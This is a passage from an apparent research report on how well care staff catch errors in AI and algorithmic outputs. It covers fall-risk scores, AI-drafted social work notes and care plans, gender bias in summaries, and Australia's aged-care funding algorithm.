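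Participants did not have to use the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that around 70% consulted it, so the effect on those who did may have been larger than the averages suggest. The trial used GPT-4o, which is more than two years old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. But the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends on how physicians respond to a plausible mistake, not on how often a model makes one.

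### Why wrong outputs get through

Errors are probably much rarer in real use than in these experiments. The physicians who got flawed advice saw it in half their cases. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on time-critical care with 35 physicians and advanced practice providers, gave each participant three incorrect recommendations out of twelve. A nurse who fully checks 20 outputs a day would find about one error a day if 5% were wrong, and one a week if 1% were. People who see errors that rarely have less reason to stay suspicious, so laboratory detection rates may overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

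When the system makes fewer errors, a reviewer's changes are also less likely to be right. If she changes 60% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones, about three quarters of her changes are right when the system's error rate is 5%, but only 38% are right when it is 1%. A nurse who learns that most of her changes were mistaken may well stop making them.

A long run of correct outputs can also discourage checking. After 200 accurate scores, the nurse has saved hours by skipping the check and has missed no errors. It is sensible to rely more on a system that has been accurate, but doing so makes her more likely to miss the next wrong output. The track record may also not apply to the resident she is assessing. Accurate scores for 200 residents without dementia are weak evidence that Mrs Hall's score is right, and a software update can make the whole record out of date without the nurse knowing.

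How the prediction is displayed also matters. In the Ohio State experiment, it appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it "swept everything else away", including the annotations. Mrs Hall's 9% appeared in green. Neither the number nor the colour shows the nurse that the answer about past falls came from a woman with dementia.

Changing how the AI's advice is presented can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, three of which had planted errors in ChatGPT's advice. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both cues together, the trial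 can't separate the effects. A traffic light like this would not have helped Mrs Hall, because the three other models would have read the same form, which didn't mention a fall.

Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites work by Cummings, mainly on aviation, which found that people often don't look for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and that urgency can strengthen this tendency. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* cites health care reviews that attribute the problem to complex tasks, mental workload and the effort of verification. The Pakistani physicians had twice as long per case as the six-minute check in the earlier examples, so extra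 time alone won't solve the problem.

Some errors show up only across many cases. If a model underrates residents with dementia by a few percentage points, each score looks reasonable on its own. EDPS describes field experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system whose developers had tried to reduce bias, and others saw recommendations from one without that correction. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A nurse who sees one resident at a time has even less chance of noticing this kind of bias.

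### When reviewers reject good advice

Under-reliance has had less attention than automation bias, but it can waste most of the benefit of a good system. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described his team's study of 227 radiologists interpreting chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than 78% of them on a standard measure of how well a reader separates patients with and without a condition. Yet the radiologists' accuracy did not improve on average when they had the AI's help. Rajpurkar attributed this to what he calls automation neglect, meaning that they gave the AI's output too little weight.

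In a study in the journal Radiology, which EDPS summarises, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy dropped significantly when a suggestion was wrong. This finding and the X-ray finding seem to conflict, but they can both hold for the same people because the first concerns cases where the AI was wrong and the second is an average over all cases. A radiologist who gives every suggestion moderate weight will follow some bad ones and miss the benefit of many good ones. According to Rajpurkar, AI help worked best when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

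*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* surveyed 239 nurses at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, in early 2025. It classed 26.8% as inclined to trust AI too much, 41.0% as balanced and 32.2% as resistant. Of the factors measured, alert fatigue was most strongly linked to an intention to override alerts. The resistant nurses also felt least safe speaking up in their teams. The study relied on a questionnaire and did not observe how nurses responded to real alerts. It also can't show whether alert fatigue made nurses resistant or resistant nurses found alerts more tiring.

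If these proportions held in care homes, training that told everyone to be more sceptical would be wrong for about a third of the staff. Those staff might also be hard to identify. A nurse who ignores an alert because most alerts are false leaves the same entry in the alert log as one who visits the resident, sees that the alert was right and still dismisses it.

### Is the combination better than the AI alone?

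Studies of overall accuracy count both kinds of mistake together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Its results are given in Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

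Both comparisons matter in long-term care because they answer different questions. A home deciding whether to give nurses a fall-risk score wants to know if they will do better with it than without it, and on average they do. Someone who relies on nurses to catch the score's mistakes needs to compare the reviewed scores with the scores alone. In experiments where the AI was better than the person, adding the person made results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Where the person was better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46).

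One experiment in the review shows how much this can matter. Participants did three tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds, with the same interface and the same AI accuracy each time.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

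The people judging hotel reviews were poor at the task and raised the error rate from 27% to 31%, while the bird-watchers were good at theirs and cut it to 10%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suspect that people who know a subject well are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. A nurse who has looked after a resident for two years may be like the bird-watchers, while an agency nurse on her first night, who knows the resident only from a screen, may be closer to the people judging hotel reviews.

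Nearly all of these experiments predate today's generative systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone (g = −0.35). AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors in individual entries are likely, but the overall pattern matches that of the earlier studies.

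In health care, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies. AI generally helped clinicians, but teams of a clinician and an AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers had expected.

These averages cover very different tasks, and both meta-analyses include warnings about how much results vary. The experiments also leave out much of what a care worker does. For example, a nurse who visits a resident because of a wrong alert may notice another problem that needs attention, which an accuracy score would not count.

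### Do explanations help?

Evidence is mixed on whether a system that shows its reasons makes its mistakes easier to see, as many developers hope. In the Ohio State study, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 analysis did link explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but according to the paper, this could reflect other features of the same experiments.

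Explanations can also do harm, because a short, plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose significantly less accurately when an incorrect recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. If Mrs Hall's 9% had come with the note "no falls in the past year", the nurse would have recognised her own entry and felt reassured.

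Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that experiments haven't given people a fair chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Among studies with AI explanations, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone when participants got no feedback (g = −0.31). With feedback, the combinations tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero.

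This comparison rests on only 24 results with both explanations and feedback, and no study deliberately varied the feedback. Berger and colleagues say experiments that do this are still needed. If their finding is right, telling reviewers afterwards which outputs were wrong may matter more than showing them explanations.

Nurses have difficulty learning from feedback when fall-risk scores are wrong, because the feedback is slow and ambiguous. When a resident with a 10% risk doesn't fall, the nurse learns almost nothing about the score's accuracy. When staff respond to a high score by walking a resident to the bathroom and she doesn't fall, the score looks like a false alarm. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Some AI outputs allow quicker feedback. For example, a nurse who checks on a resident after a fall alarm knows within minutes whether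 anyone is on the floor.

### Training and experience

All the Pakistani physicians had taken the same course on AI, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training does not prevent automation bias. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course reduced the bias. A care home can't assume that a training package will eliminate the problem just because its content looks good.

Experience seems to help somewhat. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without any explanation, tutors got 66% of the answers wrong and lay participants got 75.5% wrong. Both groups did better without suggestions. If the same gap applied to 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, experienced reviewers would catch about five more. When the AI gave written reasoning alone, the groups did not differ significantly.

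In the mammogram study that EDPS cites, wrong suggestions misled radiologists at every level of experience. Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But none of these experiments tested a reviewer who knew the patient personally, such as a carer who had washed and dressed them every morning for a year. That kind of knowledge may matter most in a care home.

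### Could routine use wear away the skill?

A nurse learns to recognise deterioration by assessing residents and seeing what happens to them. If software makes the routine assessments, she gets less practice but is still responsible for catching its mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of arrangement an irony of automation. In a passage EDPS quotes, she points out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working.

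One-session experiments can't show whether this happens. Vaccaro and colleagues say their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. To find out, researchers would have to test the same staff working without the software, once before it arrives and again after months of use, ideally alongside a group that never had it.

A gradual decline in a reviewer's detection rate would be easy to miss. Suppose it fell from 60% to 40% over two years, with the other numbers unchanged. Errors per 1,000 outputs would rise from 29.5 to 39.5, still fewer than the 50 without review, so a manager who only asked whether review was worth having would see no reason for concern. The decline would show when the system failed and the nurse had to judge residents without it.

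### What carries over to a care home?

No published experiment appears to have given care-home staff wrong AI outputs and counted how many they caught. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, a review of the field, found mostly studies of development, validation or early use. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, which covered systems that carry out tasks with some independence, included thirteen reports, and only two of them evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. In the Netherlands, Lukkien's team asked care professionals about their hopes and fears for AI, which is useful for design but does not measure how often they notice its errors.

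In health care more broadly, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies and found that most of the evidence concerned diagnosis, usually with short-term measures of task performance. Even when nurses take part, they tend to judge written cases. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 registered nurses and nine physicians evaluated 21 cases in the style of primary care.

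The finding most likely to apply to long-term care is that reviewers shift their judgement towards a wrong AI output, even when they have contradictory data and are trying to do well. Studies have found this among nursing students, physicians, radiologists and tutors, with different kinds of AI, so it probably affects care-home nurses too. There is also good evidence that reviewers add most when they know more than the system, although nobody has tested this on the decisions that staff make about residents.

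The size of the effect is much less certain. Reviewers might catch fewer errors in a care home than in an experiment because errors are rarer, checks are shorter and the same software has been right for months. But they might catch more because they know the residents and can go and look at them. The experiments did not include nursing assistants, who have the best view of residents but no authority over their scores. They also did not test errors of omission that last for weeks, such as a score that stays green while a quiet resident slowly gets worse.

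A provider that claims its nurses catch 60% of errors should be able to say how it knows. It would need a set of outputs whose correct answers it had established independently of the software, for instance by having a second nurse assess the residents without seeing the scores. It can't work out the figure by counting overrides or asking nurses whether they trust the software.

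## Can a care worker verify notes and care plans drafted by AI?

A social worker who checks an AI-drafted note has one advantage over a nurse who checks a fall-risk score, because she was present for the conversation the note describes. Her memory is evidence that did not come from the software, but she can use it only if she still remembers the visit when she reads the draft.

Software that records a conversation and drafts a note from it has several names, including AI scribe and AI transcription tool. It has spread quickly through British social work. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that studies how AI affects society.

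### From the conversation to the file

In *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, Gordon (2026) describes how she records visits in her family practice in New Jersey. She asks the patient for permission and puts her phone on the desk. If a social worker records a home visit this way, the audio can't show an empty fridge or a man holding on to the door frame, and it misses anything a daughter says on the doorstep after the recording stops. The social worker has to add these details to the notes herself.

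Speech recognition software then turns the sound into text and labels each speaker. When relatives come along, Gordon's app may have to tell three or more voices apart. NYU warns its researchers that transcription tools can add text that was not in the audio and attribute words to the wrong person. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said in CELCIS's children's care webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* that the tools can do worse with some accents and speech impediments. In long-term care, that could include people whose speech is slurred after a stroke. The worker can check the text against the recording while the recording exists.

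Next, a large language model turns the transcript into a note. If people speak 150 words a minute, a one-hour visit produces 9,000 words, and the note may have 500. The model has to leave out nearly everything, and most of what it leaves out doesn't matter. Reading the note takes about two minutes. To check that nothing important is missing, the worker could also read the transcript, which would take nearly 40 minutes at an ordinary reading speed, or listen to the whole hour again.

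The worker edits the draft, approves it and copies it into the care record. She may have only her memory to check it against, because one of the tool's main attractions is not having to take notes during the visit. Gordon likes being able to make eye contact with her patients, and social workers told Bruff's team they felt more present in meetings. Paying closer attention may help a worker remember the visit.

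The client was also there and can sometimes correct the note. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that Healthwatch England, which speaks for NHS patients, found that patients had caught serious errors in their own medical records. A client with dementia may not be able to do this, and it may not occur to anyone to show her family the draft.

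People who use the record later, such as a funding panel or a night carer, were not at the visit and usually can't listen to a recording of it. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* quotes a warning that the tools delete the original audio within 30 days as standard. Once the audio is deleted, a reader who doubts a sentence has to ask the client or the worker what happened.

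### Why omissions are the hardest errors to find

A worker who remembers the visit can at least see an invented statement on the page and object to it. Some involve only a small change in wording. In one case from Healthwatch England, a scan had found no demyelination, a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis, but an AI tool recorded that the patient had it.

Wrong attribution is harder to notice because the words are familiar. Suppose a daughter says that her father doesn't want strangers in the house, and the note presents this as his own statement. The social worker did hear the sentence, so it may not strike her as wrong when she reads the note two days later. A funding panel might then conclude that he has refused help.

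A draft can also get the emphasis wrong even if every sentence is true. "Walks to the shop on good days" and "cannot leave the house on bad days" may both be true of the same woman, but an assessor who reads only the first is likely to give her less help. So the worker has to judge whether the whole note gives a fair picture, as well as checking each sentence.

A care worker can check every statement in an AI-drafted note and still miss what the draft left out. Suppose 40 facts from a visit belong in the record, and the draft contains 37 of them plus one that nobody mentioned. A worker who checks all 38 statements can find the invented one, but to find the three missing facts she has to remember them or look in the transcript.

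A form with a heading for each topic makes gaps easy to see, such as a blank space under "eating and drinking". But the model may fill that space with "no concerns reported". The form then looks complete, and the next reader can't tell whether the social worker asked and the client said everything was fine, or nobody raised the subject.

Delay makes all four errors harder to catch, especially omissions. People generally forget the details of a conversation sooner than its gist, and a care assessment often depends on details, such as which hand a woman can no longer close. By Friday, a worker who has made eight visits since Monday may also confuse one client with another. Reading a plausible draft can change what the worker remembers, just as reading someone else's account can change an eyewitness's memory. No study seems to have measured how quickly social workers lose the ability to correct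 AI drafts, so a council that sets a deadline for approval has to guess how long to allow.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Scribe and Prejudice*, its study of AI transcription in social work, in February 2026. The fieldwork ran from spring to autumn 2025 and covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. Bruff told the webinar that the team did 39 interviews. Most were with social workers who had used the tools in adults' or children's care, and the rest were with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities.

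Most interviewees said the tools saved them time. Some had halved their time on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one interviewee who no longer turned on her laptop at weekends.

Even the enthusiasts had found errors. One social worker's draft indicated that a client had thought about suicide, which the client had never mentioned. She noticed and removed it. Others found wrong names, passages of "gibberish" and, on a child's file, a conversation about somebody's cat. One called the tool's language about the children in her care "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

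No worker told the researchers that AI errors in her own cases had reached the official record, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' files. A worker doesn't know about the errors she missed, so her confidence in her own checking is weak evidence that it works.

Checking times varied widely. Some interviewees spent about two minutes, roughly long enough to read a 500-word note once, looking for obvious mistakes before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked the draft line by line and said this used up all the time the tool had saved. CASCAIDr mentions checks that took an hour, and Parker writes that some workers spent hours. The interviews can't show how many errors either approach caught, because nobody compared the approved notes with the recordings.

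They also can't show how often the tools make mistakes, or whether social workers make fewer when they write their own notes. Some interviewees thought the tools captured things they would have forgotten. Parker accepts that AI-drafted records, used responsibly, may turn out to be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes. To find out, someone would have to compare both kinds of note with recordings of the same visits.

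CASCAIDr reports that some councils ban AI tools for legally required assessments, mental capacity decisions, and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse or neglect). Others allow them in legally required assessments if the client consents and a worker reviews the result.

At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which his team randomly gave English carers one of three accounts of a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool wrote a summary and a social worker checked it. The third also had an AI summary but did not mention a check, and carers rated it far lower on almost every measure, including whether the process treated the person fairly. The checked AI summary did better than handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, and worse on others, such as privacy. The carers read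 only that a social worker had checked the summary, not how thorough the check was.

### Did the time savings include checking?

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland piloted Magic Notes, an AI transcription tool, in its adult support and protection team. Stephen Morgan, who directs the council's social work services, told a webinar that the team saved up to nine hours a week on administration. He also said that staff must edit every note before copying it into the care record. He didn't say whether the nine hours took into account the time staff spent editing.

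Morgan plans to repeat an earlier study of how his staff spend their working time. That could settle the question if it separately records the time spent checking drafts. The council has trained 1,100 staff, but about 300 use the tool regularly. Because using it is voluntary, those 300 may be the people it suits best.

He has also asked managers to make sure records are personal to each family and don't look as if AI wrote them. This should make the notes read better, but it won't make them more accurate, and it removes signs of AI use that might have prompted a later reader to ask how someone had checked them.

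In Swindon Borough Council's adult social care pilot, the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and administrative time fell by 63%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's November press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The release accompanied the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), non-statutory guidance for England that the two departments issued together.

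The press release gives no accuracy figures and doesn't specify whether the 1.5 hours includes checking. It probably includes some, because a model needs only minutes to produce a draft. Staff may have spent the rest of the time checking the draft against the transcript or filling in parts of the form that the tool couldn't.

It also reports that the assessment conversation fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The client may have lost nothing if social workers used to spend most of that time typing while the client waited. But if they now ask fewer questions, the record will have gaps that a reviewer can't find by comparing it with the recording.

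The time saved by AI drafting depends heavily on whether checking is counted. Suppose a note used to take a care worker an hour to write, and she now spends ten minutes tidying the AI's draft. A council that compares only those two figures will report a saving of 50 minutes. If she also spends just under 40 minutes reading the transcript of a one-hour visit, the saving drops to little more than ten minutes. Both savings are accurate, but only the second allows time for a check that could find omissions.

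Councils have reasons to prefer the larger one. CASCAIDr says their evaluations mostly counted hours saved, assessments completed and visits per worker. One manager told the Ada Lovelace Institute about wanting to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. A worker who did that would have twice as many drafts to check and more conversations to remember without mixing them up. Morgan has ruled this out in Dumfries and Galloway, where he says the saved time is for better relationships with families, not extra cases.

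### A bias that no single note reveals

A care worker who read every transcript would still miss some errors. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made versions that differed only in gender. Four models then summarised both versions: Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, which were recent at the time, and Meta's BART and Google's T5, which dated from 2019.

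Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* reports 29,616 pairs of summaries, 48 for each person. A model's output can vary for many reasons, so a difference in one pair means little. But the two records in each pair described identical needs, so a consistent difference across thousands of pairs suggests that the model caused it.

Rickman's *Gender bias in large language models (LLMs) in adult social care* (2024), a plain-language summary of the study, reports that Gemma's summaries downplayed women's physical and mental health needs compared with men's, while Llama 3 showed no signs of bias. In an example from Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, a summary described an 84-year-old man as having "poor mobility", while the summary for a woman with the same notes suggested that she was "independent" despite her limitations.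 Councils allocate care according to the needs described in people's records, so wording like this could leave a woman with less help.

A social worker who received only the woman's summary could reasonably approve it, because "independent" is a fair description if she manages at home by herself. But the model would have used a different word for a man, and the worker never sees the man's version.

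Keeping count of her own cases would hardly help a care worker detect whether a model treats men and women differently. Suppose it leaves a mobility problem out of 10% of men's summaries and 15% of women's. When she finds an omission in a woman's note, she can't tell whether it would have happened to a man too, and in two out of three cases it would have. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, she would need to check nearly 700 summaries for each sex, which would take more than five years at five summaries a week. Even then, the men and women on her caseload would differ in age, health and living arrangements, differences that Rickman's method ruled out.

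A care worker could still protect each client by finding and correcting every omission, whatever caused it. Low-level but persistent bias might be harder for her to spot, as Parker notes. A council can look for that bias by auditing many summaries together, or by running gender-swapped records through a tool before buying it.

The difference Rickman found between Llama 3 and Gemma shows that the choice of model matters, and the worker who approves the notes doesn't usually make that choice. His results do not show that the tools now in use are biased, because he tested models from 2024, Google has since released newer versions of Gemma, and Digital Health notes that it is unclear which models councils are using.

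### From a note to a care plan

*AI in Social Care* (2025), a white paper from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, lists care plans among the documents that generative AI already helps write. *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care's guidance for care providers, has a section on care planning and assessment tools.

A reviewer can in principle check a note against the recording of the conversation, but a care plan sets out what staff should do, so judging it requires knowledge of both the client and good practice. Where the note has a gap, a model may fill it with advice that suits most older people. Because this advice sounds sensible, it is hard to spot when it is wrong for the client.

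In an invented case, Mr Rahman is 81, had a stroke in the spring and lives with his daughter. A social worker visits and records the assessment. Mr Rahman coughs twice while drinking his tea, and his daughter says, "It goes down the wrong way sometimes." After a stroke, this can mean that liquid is getting into the airway, which can cause pneumonia. He needs a swallowing assessment from a speech and language therapist.

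The transcript records only words, so it includes the daughter's remark but not the coughs. Her remark comes between a comment about the biscuits and a story about the neighbour's dog. Social workers have complained about this kind of small talk ending up in records, and the model leaves out all three. Its draft accurately says, "Mr Rahman eats and drinks independently and enjoys having tea with his daughter."

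The social worker opens the draft on Thursday afternoon, after six more visits. She corrects the spelling of the GP's name and deletes a sentence about the weather. She has forgotten the cough, but finding two mistakes gives her some reason to think she has checked the note properly, so she approves it.

The note goes to a home-care agency, where a manager uses a generative tool to draft a care plan from it. The draft reads, "Normal diet. Encourage fluids throughout the day." This is good advice for most older people. The manager compares the plan with the note, finds that they match, and approves the plan.

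On the first visit, a care worker gives Mr Rahman a cup of tea while he is leaning back in his armchair, and he coughs. She may recognise a swallowing problem, but because the plan doesn't mention one, she may instead assume he has a cold. Automation bias makes this more likely. She writes "drank well" in the daily record, and her colleagues do the same over the next fortnight. If a tool later summarises those entries, it may report two weeks without any difficulty drinking. That would seem to support the omission from Tuesday's note, and the recording may be gone after 30 days.

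The social worker could have caught the problem by searching the transcript for "tea" or "drink", which takes a minute, but only if she had thought to check how he swallowed. The manager had never met Mr Rahman and needed to phone his daughter to check. The care worker had the best evidence, since she was watching him drink, but she had been told to encourage him to drink.

### Coding nursing home assessments in the United States

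Leaving a resident's cough out of the notes can also affect how much a nursing home earns. American nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid complete a standard assessment of each resident, the Minimum Data Set (MDS). One item covers signs of a possible swallowing disorder over the past seven days, such as coughing or choking during meals. Staff use the assessment to plan care. When Medicare pays for the stay, the answers also help determine the daily rate, under a payment system introduced in October 2019.

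Part of that rate covers speech and language therapy. All else being equal, the home receives more for a resident who has either a swallowing disorder or a diet with altered textures, such as puréed food, and more still for a resident who has both.

A home can use software to search a resident's notes and suggest answers for the MDS. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each answer. If nobody has written down that a resident coughs at meals, the software will probably suggest that he has no signs of a swallowing disorder. As with Mrs Hall's score, comparing the answer with the record won't expose the mistake. The resident then misses an assessment he needs, and the home may be paid less than it should be.

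The opposite error can harm him too. If the software mistakes a cough from a cold for a swallowing problem, the home may receive too much money, and he may be given thickened drinks. Many people dislike these and so drink less.

Homes and payers look for these errors for different reasons. A home loses money when staff forget to record a condition, so software that finds missing codes can pay for itself. Government auditors look for codes that increased the payment but aren't supported by the resident's record. That check becomes weaker if AI also drafts the daily notes, because one false sentence in a note can then support a false code. The reviewer has to ask the nursing assistant who helps the resident eat, who may be able to say whether he coughs at meals.

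## What is left of review when assessors may not change the result?

A reviewer who spots a wrong result also needs the power to change it. In Australia, an assessor can visit an older woman at home, see that she is struggling and conclude that the government's software has set her funding too low. The assessor has independent evidence and perhaps years of clinical experience, but no authority to choose another funding level.

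The software is part of Support at Home, a federal programme that began on 1 November 2025. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages by 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were still waiting for their approved level of help.

### From the interview to a funding level

The assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital form about physical, cognitive and social needs. Depending on the answers, she may also use some of 11 validated tests, for example of memory or mobility. Two algorithms then process her entries, as EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains. One sets the level of funding, and the other sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the funding.

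Documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe the funding algorithm as having three layers. The first is what the person can do. The second is how well her needs are already met, for instance by a husband who cooks. The third covers "compounding factors", which make her care more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help.

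The result is no ongoing home support, a place in a separate programme for people with simpler needs, or one of eight Support at Home levels. Level 1 is worth 10,731 Australian dollars a year and level 8 is worth 78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A mistake of one level changes a person's funding by 5,300 to 20,000 dollars a year.

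The department insists that the tool is not AI, calling it a rules-based classification algorithm rather than a machine-learning model, as Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports. For a reviewer, that is mostly right, because the same answers always give the same level. But an internal email from October 2025 describes the third layer as a set of regression equations. Regression fits weights to past cases, so that layer looks more like a learned model whose weights no longer change.

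The email also notes that the Aged Care Rules, the regulations behind the programme, set out the first two layers but not the equations. An assessor could not have redone the whole calculation by hand from the Rules alone.

### How the override disappeared

The department's early guidance promised assessors an override, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule the algorithm* (2026). The department then scheduled a new edition of its assessment manual for 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. The covering email told assessors not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home-support level, and gave a move from level 3 to level 4 as an example.

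The override function stayed in the software. Assessors could still use it to recommend residential care or a short-term service, such as end-of-life care at home, and the system prompted them for a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor its use from the first day and to raise any use outside the guidance with the organisations that employ assessors, as part of managing their contracts. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", but an assessor who knew that her employer's contract was involved would have had good reason to avoid using the function.

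Officials prepared answers to questions they expected from these organisations. One was how anyone would know that the algorithm's outcome was right if the department was removing assessors' ability to exercise clinical judgement. In the prepared answer, officials cited the data behind the algorithm, the judgement that assessors use when completing the form and the department's plans to monitor the results. Another was whether assessors could override the outcome for First Nations people. Assessors could not, though the department advised them to consider culturally appropriate tests.

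The department justified the change by arguing that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules prescribes the criteria for each level so tightly that nobody may recommend or approve a different one. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the funding decision, but under this reading the delegate can only approve the level the algorithm produced.

HelloCare reports that Senate hearings also revealed that nobody had trialled the final version of the algorithm before its launch, and that the department had not consulted providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

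### What the 22,002 trial assessments could show

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing often points out that it built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments. Assessors collected the data in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and the consultancy Taylor Fry then reviewed it. Taylor Fry's report, which the department released, is much more cautious than the department is when it cites that number.

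Taylor Fry examined whether the data was complete, reliable and free of bias, but did not review the model the department was building from it. It judged the data mainly as a basis for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding, and it called a period of running the system this way prudent. The consultants said the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision was an important consideration in their opinion. Their review did not cover whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

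Fewer than 3% of participants, or at most 660 people, completed the scales for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence or depression. The consultants thought this was probably because most people did not meet the criteria for those tests. Few participants took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. The total of 22,002 is therefore a poor guide to how much the department knew about people with these problems.

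The department told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that it had also used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, EconoTimes reports.

According to Hindustan Times, the best way to develop a tool that estimates people's support needs is to record what care people with different needs require, and then check whether that care gave them good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated from the assessment answers how much support a person would need. If so, the algorithm approximates the opinions of experts who worked from the answers, while an assessor who disagrees with it may have met the person. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that it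 had become a prescriptive algorithm.

### The case for taking discretion away

The department argues that funding is limited and that people with similar needs should receive similar amounts. If assessors could choose the level, a woman in Perth with a more generous assessor might get more than a woman in Hobart with the same needs. The extra funding would also make someone else wait longer, and the assessor never meets that person.

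Overrides would probably also increase spending. Few assessors would want to tell a client that the algorithm had set their level too high, and few clients would ask for a lower one. Based on the one-level differences above, moving 20,000 people up one level would cost between $106 million and $400 million a year. Unless Parliament added that money, the government would have to fund fewer people or make people wait longer.

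The budget argument is weaker if money is going unspent. Head Topics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a Centre Alliance MP, told Parliament the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, a shortage of staff would limit care even if every level were correct, but that is no reason to record a person's needs as lower than they are.

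The consistency argument is also incomplete, because the algorithm guarantees the same level only for the same answers. One assessor may record that a man manages his medicines, while another notices that his pill box is still full and records that he doesn't.

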